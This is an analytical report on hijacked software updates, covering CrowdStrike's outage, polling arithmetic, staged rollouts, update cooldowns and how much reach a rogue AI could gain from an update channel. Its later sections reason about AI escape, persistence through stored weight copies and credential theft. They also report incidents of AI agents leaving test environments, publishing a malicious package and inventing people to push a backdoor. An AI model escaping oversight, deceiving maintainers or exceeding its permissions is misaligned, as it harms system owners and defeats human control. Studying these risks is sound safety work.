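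CrowdStrike had some reason to trust the new rules, because the feature they used had passed a stress test in March and four earlier sets of rules for it had worked. But CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the new rules made the sensor look for a 21st value in a list of 20. The earlier rules had accepted anything in that position, so they never triggered the fault. The program that checked new rules also missed it, because it wrongly treated the list as having 21 values. Part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, so the error crashed the whole computer.

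The repair took much longer than the spread. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers needed repair by hand. The number of Windows sensors online did not return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July.

CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small test group and then to larger and larger groups. It collects data from each group before moving to the next, and customers can decide when and where they receive the rules. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) says security firms in its antivirus partner programme must also release updates gradually and monitor the results, but gives no percentages or minimum waiting times. CrowdStrike says it meets the new requirements.

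### How many machines check in time?

How many machines a short-lived update reaches depends on the polling interval, the time between a machine's checks for updates. If every machine checks once every *T* minutes, the checks are spread evenly over time, and a bad update is available for *w* minutes, then about *w*/*T* of the machines receive it. If *w* is at least *T*, all of them do.

| Time between checks | Time the bad update is available | Share reached |
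|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 10 minutes | 0.7% |
| 5 hours, as in Chrome | 10 minutes | 3.3% |
| 5 hours | 78 minutes, as at CrowdStrike | 26% |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 50% |
| 2 minutes, as in M.E.Doc's backdoor | 199 minutes, as on 27 June 2017 | All |

Each computer sent about 100 requests, so the M.E.Doc attackers could reach nearly every backdoored machine that was switched on. A short burst like AOMEI's reaches far fewer machines, but repeated bursts reach more. If machines check once a day at random times, ten separate ten-minute bursts reach about 6.7% of them (1 − (1 − 10/1440)¹⁰).

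Update checks cluster at certain times because many updaters check when the computer starts. A hijacked update served for ten minutes at nine on a Monday morning can therefore reach many more machines than the formula predicts, and one served for ten minutes at night can reach far fewer.

An attack on Nx Console, a VS Code extension, gives a rough test of the formula. Hsu's *Postmortem* describes how an attacker published a malicious version in Microsoft's extension store on 18 May 2026. A maintainer noticed an automatic email about the unplanned release and removed the version about 18 minutes after the upload. The malicious version was available for 36 minutes on Open VSX, a separate store used by other editors.

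The Nx Console extension had more than 2.2 million installs, according to *Nx Console VS Code Extension Compromised* (Kurmi, 2026). If each copy had checked for updates once a day, the malicious version would have reached about 27,500 of them in 18 minutes. Nx recorded about 6,000 activations of that version. The formula probably overestimates the spread because many of the installs were old or belonged to people whose editor was closed.

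Microsoft counted only 28 installs of the malicious version. Hsu suspects this figure may leave out automatic updates, in which case it excludes nearly everyone affected. But the 6,000 activations may have come from fewer than 6,000 machines, since one machine can activate an extension several times.

Even this small reach may have been very useful to the attacker, because the malware stole programmers' passwords and keys. The day after the attack, GitHub disclosed that someone had copied about 3,800 of its internal code repositories after a malicious VS Code extension compromised an employee's device. GitHub did not name the extension. Kurmi reports that Nx was working with GitHub and Microsoft on the effects of the Nx Console attack, which suggests that the two incidents are connected but doesn't prove it.

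### How Chrome and Android release updates in stages

In a staged rollout, the vendor releases an update to a small share of machines first and to the rest in steps. If the first machines report problems, the vendor can stop the rollout before the update reaches everyone.

Google gives new versions of Chrome to a small percentage of users about a week early. Its *Change in release schedule from Chrome 110* explains that this lets the company find serious faults while few people are affected. One such early release for Android had reached only 0.25% of users, according to a forum post from GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android. The general release is also staged, and Chromium's *Chrome Release Cycle* says it usually reaches all users within one to two weeks.

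An edition of Chromium's *Chrome Release Cycle* from 2021 or earlier gives exact percentages. Android Central's *Why does Google push out updates and new features so slowly?* quotes Dan Morrill, then an engineer on Google's Android team, on Android's own system updates. Ubergizmo (2013) adds that devices were chosen at random when they checked for updates.

| Product | Share of users at each step | Published timing |
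|---|---|---|
| Chrome for Windows and Mac, to 2021 | 5%, 15%, 50%, 100% | |
| Chrome for Android, to 2021 | 1%, 5%, 10%, 50%, 100% | |
| Chrome for iPhone, to 2021 | 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 100% | One step a day |
| Chrome for Linux, to 2021 | 100% | At once |
| Android system updates, 2013 | 1%, 25%, 50%, 100% | 1% for one or two days, the rest over a week or two |

Staged rollouts work well against faults that users or vendors can see. In 2021, Google paused a monthly Pixel 6 update because the first phones to receive it had trouble making calls, according to 9to5Google. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty rules to 1% of the affected machines first and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

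### Would staging stop a hidden attack?

Suppose a program runs on ten million machines, and its maker sends each update to 1% of them on the first day, 10% by the second day and all of them on the third. If someone notices harm after 12 hours and the maker stops the rollout, at most 100,000 machines have the malicious version. If it takes 36 hours, up to a million do. The CCleaner malware went unnoticed for about four weeks and the ASUS malware for more than seven months. With either delay, the malicious update in this example would have reached all ten million machines.

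The chance of noticing an attack in time depends on how conspicuous the malware is. In this example, the first two days add up to only 1.1 million machine-days (100,000 plus 1 million). If discovery takes roughly 22 million machine-days, as it did with CCleaner, there is about a 5% chance that someone notices before the full release.

The cPGuard malware was much easier to notice, with one discovery in about 1,500 machine-days. At that rate, which is an equally rough estimate, an attack that reached 100,000 machines would be discovered after 22 minutes on average, and the other 9.9 million machines would be safe.

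But cPGuard's maker had fewer than 3,000 servers to update, so a 1% stage would have covered about 30 of them. Even malware this conspicuous would have had only a 2% chance of being discovered on the first day. To get the same protection, small vendors need to include a larger share of machines in the first stage or make the stages longer.

Attackers can also avoid a staged rollout. The vendor's server usually determines who gets a new version, so an intruder who controls that server can send the update to everyone at once. An attacker can instead leave the vendor's normal releases alone and send a malicious update only to chosen users, as in the Notepad++ case.

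Malware can also stay inactive during the early stages of a rollout. The malicious 3CX app waited seven days before it contacted the attackers' server, much longer than the one or two days that Android updates spent at the 1% stage. Vendors mainly look for crashes and error reports, and malware that works properly may cause neither.

### Waiting periods since 2025

In a staged rollout, the vendor decides who receives an update first. With a waiting period, sometimes called a cooldown, the user's software ignores each new version until it has been public for a set time. This gives others a chance to find any malicious code before the user installs it.

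The update tool Renovate added an option to wait before adopting new releases in 2019, before the recent attacks, because publishers on npm could withdraw a package within 72 hours and break programs that already used it. Newer waiting periods are meant to stop malware. In July 2025, GitHub added one to Dependabot, which proposes updates to the outside code that a project uses. The package tools npm, pnpm, Yarn, Bun and uv introduced similar settings in 2025 and 2026.

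VS Code followed on 3 June 2026, about two weeks after the Nx Console attack, when it began waiting two hours before automatically installing a new version of an extension. GitHub (2026) calls this a "safety buffer" for teams. Users can still update manually right away. InfoQ's *VS Code 1.123 Adds Two-Hour Extension Update Delay* (2026) reports that the delay doesn't apply to trusted publishers such as Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI, and points out that their accounts are among the most valuable to attackers. Many users thought two hours was too short. Microsoft let them change the delay in the next update, according to Neowin's *Microsoft updates Visual Studio Code with easier language model discovery*.

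Of 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, only 135 (about 9%) had turned on its waiting period by the end of April 2026, according to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026). Most of the 135 chose a simple delay for all updates, usually seven days. Warnings from automatic security checkers prompted many of the adoptions, so tool makers could probably increase adoption by adding such warnings or by making a delay the default.

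A waiting period can also fail without anyone noticing. Tanaka and colleagues found a project that had misspelt the name of the setting, so Dependabot applied no delay.

A similar failure led to the Nx Console attack. On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of tools for web developers. An Nx contributor installed one of them 77 minutes later while working on another project. That project was set to wait seven days before installing new versions, but its old version of pnpm did not support the setting and ignored it. The malware stole the contributor's GitHub login, and a week later someone published the malicious version of Nx Console as that contributor.

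A one-hour waiting period would not have blocked the TanStack package, because it would have ended 17 minutes before the installation. Hsu's claim that any waiting period would have blocked the package is therefore not quite right.

### How long would users have to wait?

A waiting period shortens the time in which automatic updates can deliver a malicious version. If the version is available for *w* hours and users wait *d* hours before installing it, only *w* − *d* hours remain, or none if *d* is greater than *w*.

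| Malicious version | Time available | Left after a two-hour wait | Left after a seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx Console in Microsoft's store, 2026 | 18 minutes | None | None |
| axios, 2026 | Up to 3 hours | Up to 1 hour | None |
| Cyberhaven, 2024 | About 23 hours | About 21 hours | None |
| CCleaner, 2017 | 28 days | Nearly 28 days | 21 days |
| ASUS, 2018 | About 5 months | About 5 months | Nearly 5 months |

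Two hours would therefore have been enough for the Nx Console attack but would have done little in the Cyberhaven case. Seven days would have covered all the attacks in the table that lasted less than a week. (For CCleaner the calculation is hypothetical, because most people downloaded the malicious version by hand.)

InfoQ cites research that found a seven-day wait would have stopped eight of ten attacks. That is consistent with the short attacks in the table, but ten is a small sample, and researchers can only include attacks that someone discovered. Tanaka and colleagues describe who uses waiting periods but leave measuring their effectiveness to later studies. In one encouraging anecdote, a pnpm user said online that the setting had saved them from two attacks within a few months.

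The table also assumes that someone would have discovered each attack just as quickly if nobody had installed the update early. This seems fair for Nx Console, where a maintainer noticed the email, and for packages that automatic scanners examine as soon as they appear. But Cisco Talos found the CCleaner malware while testing a detection product with customers. If all those customers had waited a week to update, Talos might have found the malware a week later too. Waiting periods work best when scanners, or a few volunteers with well-monitored computers, look at new versions first.

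Attackers can keep malicious code inactive for longer than any practical delay. InfoQ describes one who bought more than 30 plugins for the website software WordPress, added a backdoor and left it inactive for eight months.

A seven-day wait might have protected most M.E.Doc users from NotPetya. The attack came five days after the backdoored June update, and the newest version that was at least a week old at the time was clean. But the attackers could have delayed the attack if they had known about the wait. They also controlled the update server, so they might have been able to give the new version a false release date. A waiting period is harder to get around if the release date comes from an independent store or if the updater counts from when it first detected the version.

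### The cost of waiting

Delaying an update also delays any security fixes in it. Chrome's code is public, so attackers can sometimes work out a flaw from its fix before most users have the new version. In September 2026, Google began releasing a major version every two weeks instead of every four, largely to keep up with security threats, including new ones in the age of AI, according to HotHardware's *Google Doubles Chrome Update Velocity With New 2-Week Patch Schedule*.

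GrapheneOS often gives its users the early release of the code behind Chrome before most Chrome users have it, because the release contains security fixes. It tests these releases for longer than usual, since they may have undiscovered bugs. CrowdStrike faced the same conflict between speed and caution when it released its detection rules without a staged rollout.

Waiting to install updates helps only if it prevents more infections from malicious updates than it causes by leaving flaws unpatched. Suppose one update in 100,000 is malicious and a seven-day wait avoids 80% of the resulting infections. For a machine that would otherwise install every update immediately, waiting prevents 0.8 infections per 100,000 updates. Suppose also that one update in 1,000 fixes a serious flaw, and that attackers have a 0.5% chance of exploiting that flaw on the machine during the extra week. Waiting then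 causes 0.5 infections per 100,000 updates, so it is slightly better than updating immediately.

These numbers are invented, but they show how AI could change whether waiting helps. If AI helped attackers exploit new flaws faster and the 0.5% chance doubled, waiting would cause one infection per 100,000 updates and do more harm than good. If AI also made malicious updates more common, waiting could become worthwhile again.

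One compromise is to install urgent security fixes at once and delay all other updates. GitHub lists a fast response to critical security patches among the benefits of Dependabot's waiting period. Such an exception is safe only if someone other than the publisher decides which updates are urgent, because an attacker using the publisher's stolen account could otherwise label a malicious version as a security fix and skip the wait.

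## What would this reach give an AI seeking footholds?

Suppose an AI system, acting against its developers' wishes, hijacks the updates of one popular program and runs its own code on a million computers. Some of those computers could become footholds, machines on which it can run new code whenever it chooses. Nobody has reported an AI doing this. The human attackers described so far used very few of the machines they reached, but an AI might have other uses for such machines, and a shortage of staff would not limit it.

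### Research on AI systems that spread

*The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, discusses systems that can acquire computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt to shutdown attempts. Researchers have called this "autonomous replication and adaptation" since 2023, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote about it in 2024. According to *The Closing Window*, a dangerous system with these abilities could be extraordinarily difficult to shut down, but other such systems might spread widely while remaining far from able to cause large-scale harm.

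Other work is more practical. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk of rogue AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests whether agents copy themselves to other machines while an automatic process keeps shutting down their services. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, copied itself across four virtual machines on three continents, exploiting a different flaw each time.

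These experiments show that AI systems can copy themselves, but not that one would try to against its developers' wishes. For *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) read the instructions for a British government test in which AI agents had targeted real people. He concluded that the models had taken the rules too literally and found loopholes in them, rather than breaking them.

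If he is right, an AI might hijack an update just to finish a task. The owners of the infected computers would suffer the same harm at first, but the AI would have less reason to keep its footholds once the task was over.

### How many PCs match one accelerator?

AI companies run their models on accelerators, chips designed for AI calculations. Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator from 2022, can do roughly 1,000 trillion operations per second. The graphics hardware in an office PC might do 2 trillion, so it would take about 500 such PCs to match one H100.

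In practice it would take many more PCs. If each PC is on for eight hours a day and the malware uses a quarter of the PC's capacity, each one supplies only a twelfth of its theoretical output. The figures below are rough, and PCs vary a lot.

| Type of PC | Operations per second | PCs per H100 at full speed | PCs per H100 in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office PC | 2 trillion | 500 | 6,000 |
| Gaming PC | 50 trillion | 20 | 240 |

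A million hijacked office PCs would therefore replace about 170 accelerators. That is useful computing power, but the largest AI data centres have more than 100,000 accelerators, many of them faster than the H100.

### Why a frontier model would run badly on hijacked PCs

The most capable models are too large for one PC. Their makers rarely publish their sizes, but suppose a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) take 1,000 gigabytes. If each PC has 8 gigabytes of free memory, one copy of the model would need 125 PCs.

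A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each PC holds one slice of the model, the calculation for every token must pass through all 125 PCs in order. With a delay of 30 milliseconds between PCs, that takes 3.75 seconds per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes more than an hour. The delays between accelerators in a data centre are thousands of times shorter.

PCs also read their memory much more slowly than an H100 does, at perhaps 50 gigabytes per second compared with more than 3,000. Even if the model used only 5% of its weights for each token, reading them would add another second.

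Owners also switch their PCs off. If each PC has a 1% chance of going offline in a given hour, the chance that all 125 stay online for that hour is 0.99¹²⁵, or about 28%. Most answers would fail unless other PCs held spare copies of each slice.

The PCs could work on many answers at once, as an assembly line does, so their total output might still be large. This could suit a job like sorting millions of documents, but it would not suit an agent that has to see the result of one step before choosing the next.

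Training a new model would be even harder, because the machines have to keep exchanging their changes to the model. Uploading 1,000 gigabytes over a home connection at 20 megabits per second takes more than four and a half days. Compression can reduce the traffic, but there is a very large gap to close.

Small models avoid most of these problems. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an experimental worm around a freely available model that fits on a single graphics processor. They write that frontier models need too much computing power for self-contained malware. When their worm took over a machine with a suitable processor, it installed a copy of the model there, and weaker machines sent their queries to that copy.

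The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for a week each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. It copied itself to about 20 of them on average. It also read published warnings about three flaws that became public only after the model's training, and exploited them. But the researchers had deliberately given the machines common flaws, and small models have weaknesses such as repeating failed attacks.

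A hijacked update could give an AI many places to run small models, mostly on gaming PCs and workstations, but it would be a poor way to run the frontier model itself.

### Persistence and stored copies

Hijacked PCs are better suited to storage. If each of a million PCs had 10 gigabytes to spare, together they could hold 10,000 copies of the 1,000-gigabyte model. A small program that waits for instructions needs far less space, and many more devices could run one.

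A stored copy of an AI's weights does nothing until something loads it onto suitable hardware. According to *The Closing Window*, a group of computers that nobody monitors would very probably be enough to run a catastrophically dangerous model, and checking whether anyone had made further copies of the weights would be extremely difficult. Stored copies would make this even harder, because a clean-up that reached 99% of a million infected PCs would still miss 10,000.

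An AI would first have to get its weights out of its developer's systems, though. Hijacking a text editor's updates would help with that only if the developer's staff used the editor.

### Credentials and a few valuable networks

An AI would probably gain more from the passwords and keys on a few infected machines than from the computing power of all the infected machines. By the estimate above, a stolen cloud account with access to 100 accelerators provides as much computing power as 600,000 office PCs. The accelerators are also close together, so a frontier model would run well on them.

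Attackers already use AI to look for such accounts. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes an AI agent that spent about two weeks in October and November 2026 trying to break into Perplexity, an AI company. It was looking for credentials that would let it use two frontier models through Amazon's cloud. It failed at Perplexity, but related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies. The agent ran almost entirely on its own, though a human had apparently given it the goal.

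Programmers' computers are especially valuable footholds. The malicious Nx Console update of May 2026, for example, may have led to the theft of GitHub's internal code. An AI with a software maker's credentials could also start a cascading compromise. The consequences would be worst if that software maker were one of the few companies that can send code to most computers.

### Disruption

Disruption is the easiest gain. NotPetya needed no target list or operators. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update accidentally crashed 8.5 million computers. An AI could also cause similar damage unintentionally if a bug in its malware crashed the computers it was trying to control.

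Destroying computers would conflict with the other gains, because a computer with an erased disk is no longer a foothold and the attack would expose the hijacked update channel. An AI also needs working power grids, networks and data centres. It would have reason to destroy machines mainly if damage were its goal, or if it expected to lose access to them soon anyway, as the NotPetya attackers may have.

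### If attackers no longer need people

At two working days per PC, one person would need about 13,000 years to explore the 1.6 million PCs that reported to the CCleaner attackers. If an AI agent needed one hour per PC, 10,000 agents working at the same time would finish in 160 hours, or just under a week.

If one accelerator can run ten of those agents, the job needs 1,000 accelerators, the equivalent of six million office PCs. Attackers would then be short of computing power rather than staff, but they can buy computing power or steal cloud accounts more quickly than they can recruit and train hackers.

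Each machine where the malware is active adds to the risk of discovery, whether people or an AI control it. An AI that wanted lasting access would therefore still have to leave most of the infected machines alone.

However, an AI would probably select its targets better. It could study the report from every infected PC, while the CCleaner attackers relied mainly on a list of company domains. They chose 40 PCs, but an AI might have found several hundred valuable ones.

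Today's AI agents can also be conspicuous. The one that attacked Perplexity sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, and Perplexity's own AI agent detected them. A quieter agent would be detected less often, but if it avoided detection by working slowly, it would lose some of the advantage of speed.

### How capable are AI hackers now?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete by how long a human expert would need to do them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length had doubled about every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two models from spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than that trend. On every attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which would each take an expert at least eight hours.

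AISI also has models attack simulated company networks. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one network in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete the attack on a second network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. These networks were small and had no active defenders, and the model started with access to them. The results show that it could carry out a long attack, but they are weak evidence of whether it could stay hidden.

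Several incidents in 2026 involved real systems. In one, which OpenAI disclosed in July, its models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Moyo (2026), in *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack*, reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that it had altered any public models or software packages.

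The incident most like a hijacked update involved Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model was taking part in a simulated hacking contest. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The model found a document telling a fictional company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist. It created a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software.

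The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The package stole credentials from the scanner, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's automatic checks then removed the package.

The package was new and had no existing users, so its reach was tiny. A malicious version of an established library like axios could have reached far more systems in the same hour, but the model would first have had to take over the library's publishing account.

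AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 test runs in which AI agents had internet access and the developers' filters against hacking were off. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to persuade its maintainer to accept the change. It kept trying for 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

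The maintainer refused. Otherwise, the project might have shipped the code to its users in a normal release, as Linux distributions nearly did with the backdoored XZ Utils in 2024. AISI warns that it saw only a few such events, under unusual conditions, and that it can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. It also says that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agent.

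Anthropic saw no evidence in its own three incidents that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. In two of them, however, the affected organisations had not noticed the intrusion until Anthropic told them. (Anthropic had not yet been able to reach the third.)

Human attackers who use AI have also become fast. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal who used a team of agents to steal logins. *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), also from The Hacker News, reports that attackers using an AI tool took over three servers at an internet provider within 13 minutes. Attackers inside a provider can sometimes replace its customers' updates in transit, so fast attacks on providers can also put software updates at risk.

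### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, explains that the agents got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic says they did not reach its source code, customer conversations or model weights.

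The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic told the Washington Post that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's software before giving up and turning to the other companies' products (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). The 12 hours may therefore cover only the successful part of the attempt. Both companies have an interest in their own version, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic has to protect its reputation.

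Even by Anthropic's account, AI agents found a way into a leading AI company within days, through its suppliers' software. The attackers who used X_TRADER to get into 3CX apparently took about eleven months to produce a malicious release, although breaking into business software is only the first part of producing one.

The intrusion is much weaker evidence about whether an AI could keep control of many machines. The agents entered a few systems at one company. Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off the access the same day. To keep control of a million PCs, an AI would need malware that works on many kinds of computer and servers that can handle reports from all of them. The CCleaner attackers' server ran out of disk space within weeks. The AI would also have to keep its access after security firms began looking for it.

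An AI that took over an update channel could use the updater to deliver its code, without breaking into each machine separately. The cPGuard attacker infected about 2,950 servers less than a day after the first known probe. Current AI systems may therefore be closer to being able to reach a million machines than to being able to keep control of them.

### Could the vendor simply send a clean update?

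Often it could, as cPGuard's maker did. If an AI's malware existed only in the hijacked program, the AI could lose most of its footholds within days of discovery.

A clean update won't fix a computer if the malware has blocked the updater, as it did at eScan, or has installed something else that the update doesn't remove. Others may then be able to help, as antivirus companies did in South Korea by removing a vulnerable login program from people's PCs. But no repair can undo the theft of passwords, so an AI that collected them in its first few hours could keep using them until their owners changed them.

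### Is cloud computing easier to get?

This objection seems right for computing power. If renting an H100 costs $3 an hour, the 170 H100s that match a million office PCs would cost about $12,000 a day, or roughly one cent per PC. An AI with some money would hardly need to hijack an update to get that much computing power, and one without money could steal someone else's access.

Symantec found criminals using an AI agent that hijacks other people's models to carry out attacks without human help, according to *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026). *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes what seems to be the same agent, which searches the internet for unprotected models and recruits them for a cryptocurrency-mining operation.

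Cloud computing would give an AI a less lasting foothold. A cloud company can shut down an account at once, while a million infected PCs belong to many separate owners. The cloud also doesn't provide entry to hospitals, ministries or software companies, as a hijacked update might. The objection therefore removes one reason for an AI to hijack updates but leaves the others mostly intact.

### Will defenders' AI keep up?

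Defenders have had some successes. Hugging Face used AI of its own to detect and analyse the July intrusion. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their experimental worm to find and repair flaws before attackers can use them.

Defenders also have an advantage in update channels, because a check at a registry or app store protects every user at once. PyPI, for example, automatically removed the malicious package within an hour, but that was too late for 15 systems, including a malware scanner.

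AI companies and large registries can afford the best security tools and the staff to act on the warnings those tools produce. Many of the vendors whose updates attackers have hijacked are much smaller, so better defences at Microsoft or Google would do little to protect a computer that also accepts updates from a small vendor.
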